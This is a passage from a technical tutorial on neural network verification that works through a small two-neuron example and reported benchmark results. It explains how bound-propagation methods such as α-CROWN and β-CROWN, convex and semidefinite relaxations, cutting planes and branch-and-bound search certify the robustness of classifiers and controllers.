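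For the same reason, α-CROWN can use different slopes for the same neuron when it bounds different quantities. For example, the lower bound on $y$ needs slope 0 for the first neuron, while the lower bound on $\tfrac12|z_1|$ needs slope $\tfrac12$. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds on hidden layers together with those on the output. This helps because tighter values of $l$ and $u$ also bring the upper lines closer to the ReLU. However, every step of gradient ascent requires a new round of bound propagation.

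A common alternative is to give a linear programming solver all the inequalities, including both lower lines for each ReLU, and let it find the best bound. Zhang and colleagues found this orders of magnitude slower than CROWN, even on small networks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe α-CROWN's bounds as competitive with those from linear programming, while the computation still runs efficiently on a GPU.

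In the example, α-CROWN improves only the lower bound. The upper bound on $y$ uses the upper lines of both neurons, which don't depend on $\alpha$, so it stays at 3 although the true maximum is 2. A linear programming solver also returns 3, because at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, both $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal 1, and the triangle around each ReLU allows an output of 1.5. To get below 3, a verifier has to bound the two neurons jointly or split the query into cases.

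## The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

The upper bound of 3 in the example reflects a general limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that no method that relaxes each neuron separately can get tighter bounds than a linear program built from the triangles around the ReLUs. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to measure how tight the linear program's bounds are.

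### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

Take an unstable neuron whose input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, and write $h$ for its output. The triangle relaxation replaces $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with three inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$ is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, meaning the smallest set without dents or holes that contains the graph. DeepPoly and CROWN use the same upper edge but only one lower line, so their shapes contain the triangle and some extra points.

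The linear program has variables for the inputs and for every $z$ and $h$ in the network. It contains the limits on the inputs, an equation for each linear layer, and a triangle for each unstable neuron. For the upper bound in the example, the solver maximises $h_1 + h_2$ subject to

$$-1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1, \quad z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_i \ge 0, \quad h_i \ge z_i, \quad h_i \le \tfrac12 z_i + 1.$$

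The solver returns the familiar 3, at $x = (1,0)$, where the real network outputs 2.

To get the best possible $l$ and $u$ for the triangles, a verifier has to solve two smaller linear programs for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output.

### Why separate relaxations cannot do better

Any convex set that soundly covers the graph of a ReLU must contain the triangle. Methods such as DeepPoly therefore use sets that contain it, so the maximum they compute is at least as high as the one computed with the triangle.

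Methods based on the Lagrangian dual are subject to the same limit, although they keep the original ReLU equations. They let a solution violate the equations but add a weighted penalty to the objective for each violation. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, and the method searches for the weights that give the best one. Once the weights are fixed, the problem splits into a small problem for each neuron, which is to minimise a linear function over the graph of one ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over the graph as over its convex hull, which is the triangle. Salman and colleagues proved that the best weights give exactly the value of the linear program. Their result also covers sigmoid, tanh and some forms of max-pooling, with the convex hull of each function in place of the triangle.

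This limit is the convex relaxation barrier. α-CROWN can come close to it but cannot cross it.

The barrier applies to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of the single number $z$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by relaxing one neuron together with the separate inputs that make up $z$. Suppose a network computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The triangle relaxation gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12$, which bounds the output by 1.5. But $x_1$ is at most 1, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$ also holds, and this inequality gives the true maximum of 1. A neuron with many inputs has very many such inequalities, so the verifier has to search for useful ones.

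### How much precision the barrier costs

The theorem shows that the linear program is the best of its class, but its bounds could still be too loose to be useful. Salman and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using a cluster of 1,000 computers. They compared the linear program with a fast dual method that sets the dual variables by a fixed rule. They also ran projected gradient descent attacks and an exact solver with a one-hour limit.

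They measured robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some change within the radius. Counterexamples give a lower limit on this share and proofs give an upper limit. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. "Adversarial" training adds images altered by an attack to the training data. Training "for proof" directly improves the bounds of the fast dual method.

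| Training | Radius | Lower limit, exact solver | Upper limit, exact solver | Upper limit, linear program | Upper limit, fast dual method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For proof | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

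In the first row, the exact solver proved that the network is robust on at least 86.5% of the images, but the linear program proved this for only 73.6%. That is a large loss for a network with just 200 hidden neurons. For the network trained to be easier to verify, the loss was under three percentage points.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest radius each method could certify, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the linear program certified. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. These factors may somewhat overstate how loose the linear program is, because the attack may have missed closer counterexamples, a problem that doesn't affect the exact results in the table.

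Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier matters less if developers can train networks that loose bounds are enough to verify, as Gowal and colleagues did with intervals. For a network that someone else has already trained, the verifier must use a tighter relaxation or split the query.

### Bounding several neurons together

The two triangles in the example fail because they combine behaviours that cannot occur together. At $x = (1,0)$, each triangle allows an output of 1.5 because the point $(1, 1.5)$ lies three quarters of the way along the line from $(-2,0)$ to $(2,2)$. But $z_1$ equals 2 only at $x = (1,1)$, where $z_2$ is 0, so the two neurons cannot both be near the top of their ranges.

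A joint relaxation uses this fact. The possible pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ form a diamond, $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, and not the full square from $-2$ to $2$. Over the diamond, the convex hull of both neurons includes the inequality

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 (z_1 + z_2) + 1.$$

The separate triangles give the same inequality with 2 in place of 1. Substituting $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$ into the joint version turns its right-hand side into $x_1 + 1$. The left-hand side is $2x_1$ if both neurons are on, and $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$ if only one is on. None of these exceeds $x_1 + 1$, because both inputs are at most 1 in absolute value, so the joint inequality holds. Since $x_1 \le 1$, it gives $y \le 2$, the true maximum.

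The joint convex hull is tighter than the two triangles over the diamond, but not over the full square. To benefit from the joint hull, a verifier must therefore first bound combinations such as $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) identifies k-ReLU, which the verifier kPoly uses, as the first method to relax several neurons together. It takes a group of up to $k$ unstable neurons, splits the set of their possible inputs by sign, applies the ReLUs exactly to each part, and computes the convex hull of all the results. The inputs to $k$ neurons can split into $2^k$ parts, and convex hulls take a lot of computation, so the groups have to be small.

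PRIMA computes an approximate hull instead, which takes less computation, so it can handle more groups of neurons. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) report in *PRIMA* that it proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 30% and 34% more on sigmoid and tanh networks, respectively. It also verified a network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

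*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) applies joint bounds to only two or three neurons instead of all of them. The method estimates which unstable neurons loosen the output bounds most, picks the worst few in one layer, and computes inequalities like the one above for their sums and differences. Two neurons have 4 such combinations, three have 20, and four already have 72. For each combination, the method considers every on/off case of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest constant, so that the inequality holds in every case.

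Shmuel and Katz built this into Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and used it only for the initial bounds. They tested it on 344 MNIST robustness queries with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 301 queries with the partial method and 202 with DeepPoly bounds alone. It solved only 94 with joint bounds on nearly all unstable neurons, since computing them used up much of the time. The difference was largest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, at radius 0.02, where the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries, DeepPoly solved 33, and the full method solved none.

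On one network with more complicated activation functions, the full method solved the most queries. It solved all 36, while the partial method solved 29, but it took an average of 108 minutes per solved query, compared with under a minute for the partial method. The full method was Shmuel and Katz's own implementation, so the experiment does not show how PRIMA would have performed. The networks were also small and had only fully connected layers.

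### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is a linear inequality added to a relaxation to remove some impossible points without removing any real counterexample. Verifiers often write cuts using a variable $\delta_i$ for each unstable neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The neuron's output $h_i$ is at most $u_i$ when it is on and 0 when it is off, so $h_i \le u_i \delta_i$. An exact solver allows $\delta_i$ to be only 0 or 1. Also allowing fractions between 0 and 1 makes the problem easy to solve but brings back the triangle relaxation.

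Suppose we want to prove $y < 2.5$ in the example. The linear program gives 3, which isn't enough. But if both neurons are on, $y$ equals $2x_1$ and is at most 2, so that case contains no counterexample. The verifier can therefore add the cut

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1.$$

Both neurons have $u_i = 2$, so $h_1 + h_2 \le 2(\delta_1 + \delta_2) \le 2$. This rules out any counterexample, so the property holds.

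BICCOS, published in 2024, obtains cuts this way, from cases that a branch-and-bound search has already ruled out. GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, takes cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver. It gives each cut a multiplier and optimizes the multipliers together with α-CROWN's slopes, so bound propagation can use the cuts without solving a linear program. Ladner and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as building on both methods.

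Finding the cuts takes most of the extra computation. Shmuel and Katz note that solving mixed-integer programs to find them may not scale to larger networks, and that cuts from earlier branching are not available for the initial bounds. A cut helps only if it removes the points that make the bound loose, and most possible cuts don't.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation considers all pairs of neurons in a layer at once. It starts from the fact that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is equivalent to

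$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

The last equation contains products of variables, which a linear program cannot handle. The relaxation replaces each product with an entry in a matrix. The entries need not equal the products, but the matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the variables, computed from these entries, cannot be negative. This condition connects every neuron to every other one.

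With $n$ neurons the matrix has about $n^2$ entries, and solving the problem takes time proportional to about $n^3$. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with modern solvers and hardware. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can also be tighter than a semidefinite one, for example when each layer has only one neuron.

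SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite approach to derive a better linear bound, which it passes through the network as α-CROWN would. This needs one extra parameter per layer instead of $n^2$. The method is designed for regions defined by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), where ordinary bound propagation gives loose bounds. Such a region is a ball, but α-CROWN bounds each ReLU as if the region were a box. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, this factor is about 55. Chiu and colleagues prove that their bound can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times tighter.

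The developers tested SDP-CROWN on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and a Euclidean radius of 8/255. It proved 63.5% of the test images robust in 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN proved 2.5% and BICCOS 6%. However, they had trained this network to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the outputs can move for a given change in the input. Just multiplying the layers' constants proved 47.5% of the images robust in about a second.

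SDP-CROWN is less effective on networks without such training. A linear layer turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN covers with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. If the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin, the cover is much too large. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape by storing it as the result of applying the linear layer to an earlier set. The method avoids a full semidefinite program by using a stricter condition that a GPU can check from the sizes of the matrix entries, and it lets the slopes of the linear bounds vary freely.

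The next table gives the share of images that each method proved robust on five networks without Lipschitz training. The "attack limit" is the share on which projected gradient descent found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can exceed it.

| Network | Euclidean radius | Attack limit | Affine-image, no splitting | Affine-image, with splitting | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | α-CROWN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
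| MNIST, CNN-small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 69% | 86.5% | 42% | 30.5% | 3% |
| MNIST, CNN-small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 33% | 3.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 34.5% | 25% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 39.5% | 49% | 9% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 37.5% | 42% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 0.5% |

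Even without splitting, the new method verified more images than BICCOS, which splits and adds cuts, on all five of these networks and on nine others with Lipschitz training. It was also faster, taking 21 seconds per image on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 104 for BICCOS, which had a limit of 150.

These results do not carry over to the maximum norm, which most robustness benchmarks use. With that norm the input region is a box, so α-CROWN does not have to enlarge it. The same radius also allows much smaller changes in the Euclidean norm than in the maximum norm. At a Euclidean radius of 8/255, a change spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves each by about a seventh of one brightness step.

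*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses a type of program that is a compromise between linear and semidefinite programs. It applies tighter methods only to the rival classes that methods needing less computation leave undecided. *(DNN)^2* (2026) tightens the semidefinite relaxation by also requiring every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. On a small test network, this relaxation found the exact optimum in 95% of queries, while ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as networks grew. It is an open question whether the tighter relaxation stays exact on larger trained networks.

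### What each relaxation can represent exactly

A network's weights affect how tight its bounds are, so two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. This raises the question of whether every function can be computed by some network with tight bounds.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that even interval bounds are enough in principle for approximate answers. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function within that tolerance. For every box of inputs, interval bounds on this network are also within the tolerance of the function's true range on that box. The proof constructs the network, but it does not show that training would find a similar one or that the network would be a practical size.

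*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) considers functions made of finitely many linear pieces, the functions that ReLU networks compute. If such a function is convex and has one input, some network represents it with exact DeepPoly bounds, which is not true of interval bounds. But with two inputs, even under the triangle relaxation, no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact bounds on every box of inputs, however many neurons it uses. Relaxing the ReLU in $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ together with its inputs does give exact bounds, as in the earlier calculation.

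The two results are compatible because a tolerance can be as small as you like without being zero. A property with some margin could therefore still have a network that is easy to verify, even if exact bounds are impossible.

Mao and colleagues proved that joint relaxations can also give arbitrarily loose bounds, even when a verifier computes the best possible convex relaxation of each whole layer. In their example, the first layer of a network with two inputs can output the points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, but not $(1,1)$, which is halfway between them. Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the third. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$ from the first layer's outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$. This is at least 1 for every point the first layer can produce, but 0 at $(1,1)$. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0, and scaling up the output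 weights makes the error as large as desired.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues insert extra layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two critical parts of the network are too far apart for the relaxation to connect them. Relaxing all layers at once would give exact bounds, but computing them is as hard as answering the original query. A proof checker has confirmed all of these theorems.

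Mao and colleagues also show that for any network and any one region, there is an equivalent network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction adds neurons that clip the output at its true minimum and maximum, so building the network requires the same bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. With this clipping, even interval bounds would be exact on that region.

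Splitting the region is more useful. If the parts are small enough that each layer maps every part to a convex set, the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on every part. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this splitting requires no more parts than a search that relaxes neurons separately and stops only when every neuron is stable. In one family of networks, it requires exponentially fewer parts and exponentially less time than a search with DeepPoly bounds.

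## Branch and bound, which buys completeness with time

Branch and bound splits an undecided query into smaller ones, bounds each separately, and keeps splitting those that are still undecided. Given enough time, a verifier built this way can settle any query about a ReLU network, even when it uses a fast method whose bounds are mostly approximate.

### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of undecided subproblems, which at first contains only the original query. It then works through these steps:

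1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a bound on the output over it.
2. Test the bound. If it proves the property there, or if the subproblem turns out to contain no inputs at all, discard the subproblem and go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, attack the subproblem by running the network on promising inputs inside it. If one of them breaks the property, stop and report "violated".
4. Choose a split, such as the sign of one unstable neuron, and add the two halves to the list.
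5. If the list is empty, report "proved". If not, return to step 1.

The subproblems form a tree with the original query at the root. The leaves are the subproblems that the verifier closed without splitting them.

In the earlier two-neuron example, the verifier must prove that $y$ is at most 2.5. The upper bound at the root is 3, which is too high to prove this. An attack finds no counterexample, because none exists, so the verifier splits on the sign of $z_1$.

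If $z_1 \le 0$, the first ReLU outputs zero and only the second needs its upper line. This gives $y \le \tfrac12 z_2 + 1 \le 2$, which closes the subproblem. If $z_1 \ge 0$, the first ReLU outputs $z_1$ itself, and

$$y \;\le\; z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 + 1 \;=\; \tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 3.$$

This is no better than the bound at the root, so the verifier splits this case on $z_2$. If $z_2 \le 0$, then $y = z_1 \le 2$. If $z_2 \ge 0$, then $y = z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$. All three leaves now have a bound of 2, which completes the proof.

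### Splitting neurons or splitting inputs

The verifier could also have cut the input box. Cutting it at $x_1 = 0$ gives upper bounds of $\tfrac43$ on the left half and $\tfrac83$ on the right half. Cutting the right half at $x_2 = 0$ then gives two quarters, each with an upper bound of exactly 2.5. This proof also takes three leaves, but it only just succeeds.

If the claim were $y \le 2$, the same three neuron leaves would still prove it because their bounds are exact, but input splitting would never finish. In any box with a corner at $(1,1)$, $z_2$ can have either sign, so the upper line of the second ReLU lies above zero at that corner. The bound on $y$ therefore stays slightly above 2, however small the box becomes.

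Input splitting produces smaller boxes, which any bound propagation method can handle without changes. A smaller box also narrows the ranges of many neurons at once, whereas splitting on a neuron directly narrows only that neuron's range. However, input splitting scales poorly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs once gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph would give $2^{3072}$, and halving the range of just one value changes very little.

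Verifiers therefore tend to split inputs if a network has few of them, and to split neurons otherwise. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) splits inputs for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and for neural controllers, but neurons for image classifiers. The verifier PyRAT follows a similar rule, according to its developers in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. CORA, another entrant, splits both inputs and neurons.

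### Why the search is complete for ReLU networks

Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron on a path, a linear program can either prove the property on that subproblem or find a counterexample. With $k$ unstable neurons, a path has at most $k$ splits, so the search must end. The worst case is $2^k$ leaves, and Zhou and colleagues point out that this number halves for each neuron that tighter bounds stabilize, so stabilizing ten neurons reduces it by a factor of about a thousand.

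This argument doesn't apply to curved activation functions, because a sigmoid is still curved on every piece, however short, whereas a ReLU becomes linear after one split. GenBaB, published in 2025 and built into α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to such functions. It splits a neuron at a chosen point $s$, which need not be zero, into the cases $z \le s$ and $z \ge s$, and computes new linear bounds for each. Halving a short interval shrinks the gap between the curve and its linear bounds to about a quarter, but the gap never reaches zero.

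If a property holds with some margin, enough splits can still bring the error below that margin. If it holds with no margin, the search may never end, as with input splitting in the example with $y \le 2$. The search no longer guarantees an answer, but a "proved" verdict is as sound as before.

Similar searches can also split things other than neurons. Akinwande and colleagues verify a neural controller together with the machine it controls. Their program can split either a neuron in the controller or the range of one of the machine's state variables, such as its speed. Splitting the range tightens the bounds on the machine's physics.

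### β-CROWN

A neuron split adds a condition such as $z_1 \le 0$, which cuts the input box along a slanted line. Ordinary back-substitution cannot use this condition, because its last step takes the worst case over the whole box, including the part the split removed. A linear program can include the condition directly, but solving one for every subproblem is slow.

In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a way to include the condition in bound propagation. Suppose back-substitution for some output ends with the expression $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, and we want its maximum on the branch $z_1 \le 0$. The maximum over the whole box is 1.5, at $(1,1)$, but $z_1$ equals 2 there, so this point is not on the branch.

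Choose any number $\beta \ge 0$. On the branch, $-\beta z_1$ is never negative, so adding it to the expression cannot lower its value. Since $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$,

$$x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 \;\le\; x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \beta(x_1 + x_2) \;=\; (1-\beta)x_1 + (\tfrac12 - \beta)x_2 \;\le\; |1-\beta| + |\tfrac12 - \beta|.$$

With $\beta = 0$, the bound is 1.5, as before. It falls as $\beta$ grows, reaches 0.5 at $\beta = \tfrac12$, stays there until $\beta = 1$, and then rises. The true maximum on the branch is also 0.5, at $(1,-1)$.

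The number $\beta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight attached to a constraint. On the branch $z_1 \ge 0$, the verifier adds $+\beta z_1$ instead. For a lower bound, the signs on both branches are reversed. In a deep network, the verifier adds the term when back-substitution reaches the split neuron's layer, then continues towards the input as usual. Each split neuron has its own multiplier.

Every non-negative $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the multipliers by gradient ascent together with α-CROWN's slopes, $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues proved that the best choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the same bound as the linear program with the split conditions included, provided both use the same bounds on the hidden neurons. If β-CROWN also optimises those hidden bounds, its final bound can be tighter than the linear program's.

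The multipliers also let the verifier detect combinations of signs that cannot occur. Add a third neuron with input $z_3 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. No input satisfies both $z_1 \le 0$ and $z_3 \ge 0$, but plain CROWN does not use these conditions and may return a bound that leaves the subproblem open. With the same multiplier on both conditions, β-CROWN adds $-\beta z_1 + \beta z_3$, which equals $-\beta$. Increasing $\beta$ lowers the upper bound without limit, so the verifier can close the subproblem.

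This is why Wang and colleagues could prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. With plain CROWN, it is complete only if a linear programming solver checks for impossible combinations.

In the β-CROWN experiments, an earlier GPU verifier that ignored split conditions needed an average of 2,455 branches and 106 seconds per property on the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks. β-CROWN needed 205 branches and 6 seconds with an ordinary rule for choosing splits.

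### α,β-CROWN as a system

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It usually begins with an attack. It then uses α-CROWN to bound the hidden neurons and the output over the whole region. If these bounds prove the property, the verifier stops.

Otherwise it starts branch and bound. It takes many subproblems from the list, splits them, and bounds all the halves together on a GPU, using β-CROWN to include the split conditions. Cutting planes from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS can tighten the bounds further, and GenBaB handles activation functions other than ReLU. According to the developers' description in Kaulen et al., the program also uses mixed-integer programming, with the 0-or-1 variables $\delta_i$, for smaller networks. The tight neuron bounds from α-CROWN make the exact solver's search easier.

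This system is fast largely because it bounds subproblems quickly. Wang and colleagues tested verifiers on 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. An older verifier, which solved a linear program for each subproblem, averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN averaged 208,018 branches in 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. It explored about 4,000 times as many branches per second, partly because it ran on a GPU.

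Combining many rough bounds can also verify more images than computing a single precise bound. The next table gives the share of images proved robust on two adversarially trained networks and the average time per image. The perturbation radius in the maximum norm is 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 network. SDP-FO is a semidefinite programming method from 2020.

| Method | MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | Time | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | Time |
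|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CROWN or DeepPoly, no splitting | 1.0% | 0.1 s | 21.5% | 0.5 s |
| SDP-FO, no splitting | 43.4% | over 20 h | 32.8% | over 25 h |
| PRIMA, no splitting | 44.5% | 136 s | 38.0% | 344 s |
| β-CROWN with splitting (2021) | 70.5% | 21 s | 46.5% | 32 s |
| BICCOS (2024) | 76.0% | 7 s | 51.0% | 11 s |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS (2025) | 76.0% | 6 s | 51.5% | 8 s |
| Attack limit | 76.5% | | 65.0% | |

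The first four rows come from Wang and colleagues, who copied the SDP-FO results from its developers' paper, and the next two come from Zhou and colleagues. The times are not strictly comparable. When Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN on the MNIST network, it took 4 seconds and proved 71% of the images, so newer hardware and software, or a different way of averaging, may explain much of the apparent speed-up since 2021. The gain in proved images is more reliable. The best methods come within half a percentage point of the attack limit on the MNIST network, but 13.5% of the images remain undecided on the CIFAR-10 network.

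### Choosing which neuron to split

In the two-neuron example, the order of the splits doesn't matter because the neurons are symmetric. In a larger network, a poor choice of neuron to split can leave the bound almost unchanged and create two subproblems that are each as hard as the original.

BaBSR, a widely used rule, scores every unstable neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest score. The scores take little time to compute but can be wrong. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few neurons with the best BaBSR scores, runs bound propagation on each candidate split, and picks the one that improves the bound most. On the small CIFAR-10 network above, β-CROWN averaged 509,609 branches and 226 seconds with BaBSR, but 208,018 branches and 118 seconds with FSB.

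Another approach is to train a second neural network to choose the splits. In the older program based on linear programming, this reduced the average number of branches from 1,021 to 565, and the time from 2,368 seconds to 1,795. A bad choice by the second network wastes time, but it cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier still bounds both halves.

The order in which the verifier takes subproblems matters mostly when the property is false. The verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so it helps to start with the subproblem that looks most likely to contain one. If the property is true, the verifier has to close every leaf, whatever the order.

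### Clip-and-Verify

A bound that fails to prove a property over a whole region may still prove it over part of that region. In the two-neuron example, back-substitution at the root gives $y \le x_1 + 2$. This proves $y \le 2.5$ wherever $x_1 \le 0.5$, so a counterexample could exist only where $x_1 > 0.5$. An ordinary search discards this information and keeps only the upper bound of 3.

Clip-and-Verify uses it to shrink the box. With $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1, both $z_1$ and $z_2$ range from $-0.5$ to 2, and the upper line for each ReLU becomes $0.8z + 0.4$. Adding the two lines gives

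$$y \;\le\; 0.8(z_1 + z_2) + 0.8 \;=\; 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \;\le\; 2.4,$$

which proves the property without any splits.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It replaces what is left of a region with the smallest box around it, which takes very little computation but doesn't always help. On the branch $z_1 \le 0$, the remaining inputs form a triangle whose smallest enclosing box is the original box, so the bound on $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ stays at 1.5.

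Complete clipping instead uses the inequality itself when it bounds a neuron. This gives the same expression as in β-CROWN, $|1-\beta| + |\tfrac12-\beta|$. Its slope changes only at $\beta = \tfrac12$ and $\beta = 1$, so the method can sort these breakpoints and find the exact minimum without gradient ascent. With several inequalities, it optimises one multiplier at a time, which still gives a valid bound but may not give the tightest one.

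Both methods tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, which verifiers usually compute once at the root and then reuse. For one network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, recomputing these bounds took about 10 seconds per subproblem, while updating them on a clipped box took 0.3 seconds. Complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while the solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations.

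The next table compares the methods on three benchmarks with input splitting. Times are totals over the properties that each method proved. Relaxed clipping here includes a reordering of operations, so the verifier splits a box before clipping each half.

| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Time | Proved |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN, no clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 s | 138 |
| | Relaxed clipping | 2,557,715 | 150 s | 139 |
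| | Complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 s | 139 |
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | α,β-CROWN, no clipping | 142,293,985 | 115 s | 40 |
| | Relaxed clipping | 66,412,652 | 98 s | 40 |
| | Complete clipping | 5,334,421 | 84 s | 40 |
| Networks for computer systems (nn4sys) | α,β-CROWN, no clipping | 4,440,252 | 1,581 s | 194 |
| | Relaxed clipping | 2,300,894 | 1,166 s | 194 |
| | Complete clipping | 2,141,288 | 2,846 s | 194 |

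A smaller search tree doesn't always mean a faster proof. On the controller benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but saved only 27% of the time. On nn4sys, it removed more than half of the subproblems, but verification took 80% longer because each one needed more work.

On these benchmarks, clipping mostly reduced the computation needed for existing proofs and added only one new proof. It mattered more for two harder properties of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to prove either within three days. Complete clipping proved the first in 22 hours, after about 1.1 billion subproblems, and the second in 29 hours. Relaxed clipping proved only the first, in 58 hours.

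Clipping also works with neuron splits and other activation functions. On a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, it raised the share of proved properties from 59% to 61% and halved the average time to about 11 seconds.

### Skipping levels of the tree

BMINER reduces the number of subproblems that the verifier has to bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that bounds nearly always improve along a path, because each split removes some error. An ordinary search still computes a bound after every split, even if the first ten are certain to fail.

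BMINER estimates how many splits a path will need and makes them all at once. Suppose the lower bound on a margin is $-6$ at the root and $-4$ after two splits. The bound has risen by 1 per split and at that rate would reach zero at the sixth, so BMINER jumps there. If the bound is still negative, it estimates again and goes deeper. If it has made more splits than needed, it searches backwards for the first split at which the proof succeeds. It then adds the untested sides of all the splits it made to the list, because a proof for one path doesn't cover the others.

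The assumption that bounds improve after a split can fail with α,β-CROWN, because gradient ascent may find worse slopes. On four of the five test networks, at least 97% of paths had bounds that never got worse, but on the fifth only 72% did. Such failures slow verification but don't affect soundness.

Ren and colleagues tested BMINER on 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The better of its two versions reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. In the best case it took 44.7% less time than α,β-CROWN, and in the worst case 16.7% more. It proved 373 properties and found 12 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 364 and found 7. All programs ran on an eight-core processor without a GPU, so the experiment does not measure how much time BMINER would save where α,β-CROWN can bound subproblems in large batches.

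The same test included Oliva, a program that first searches the parts of the tree that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It found 44 counterexamples but proved only 284 properties.

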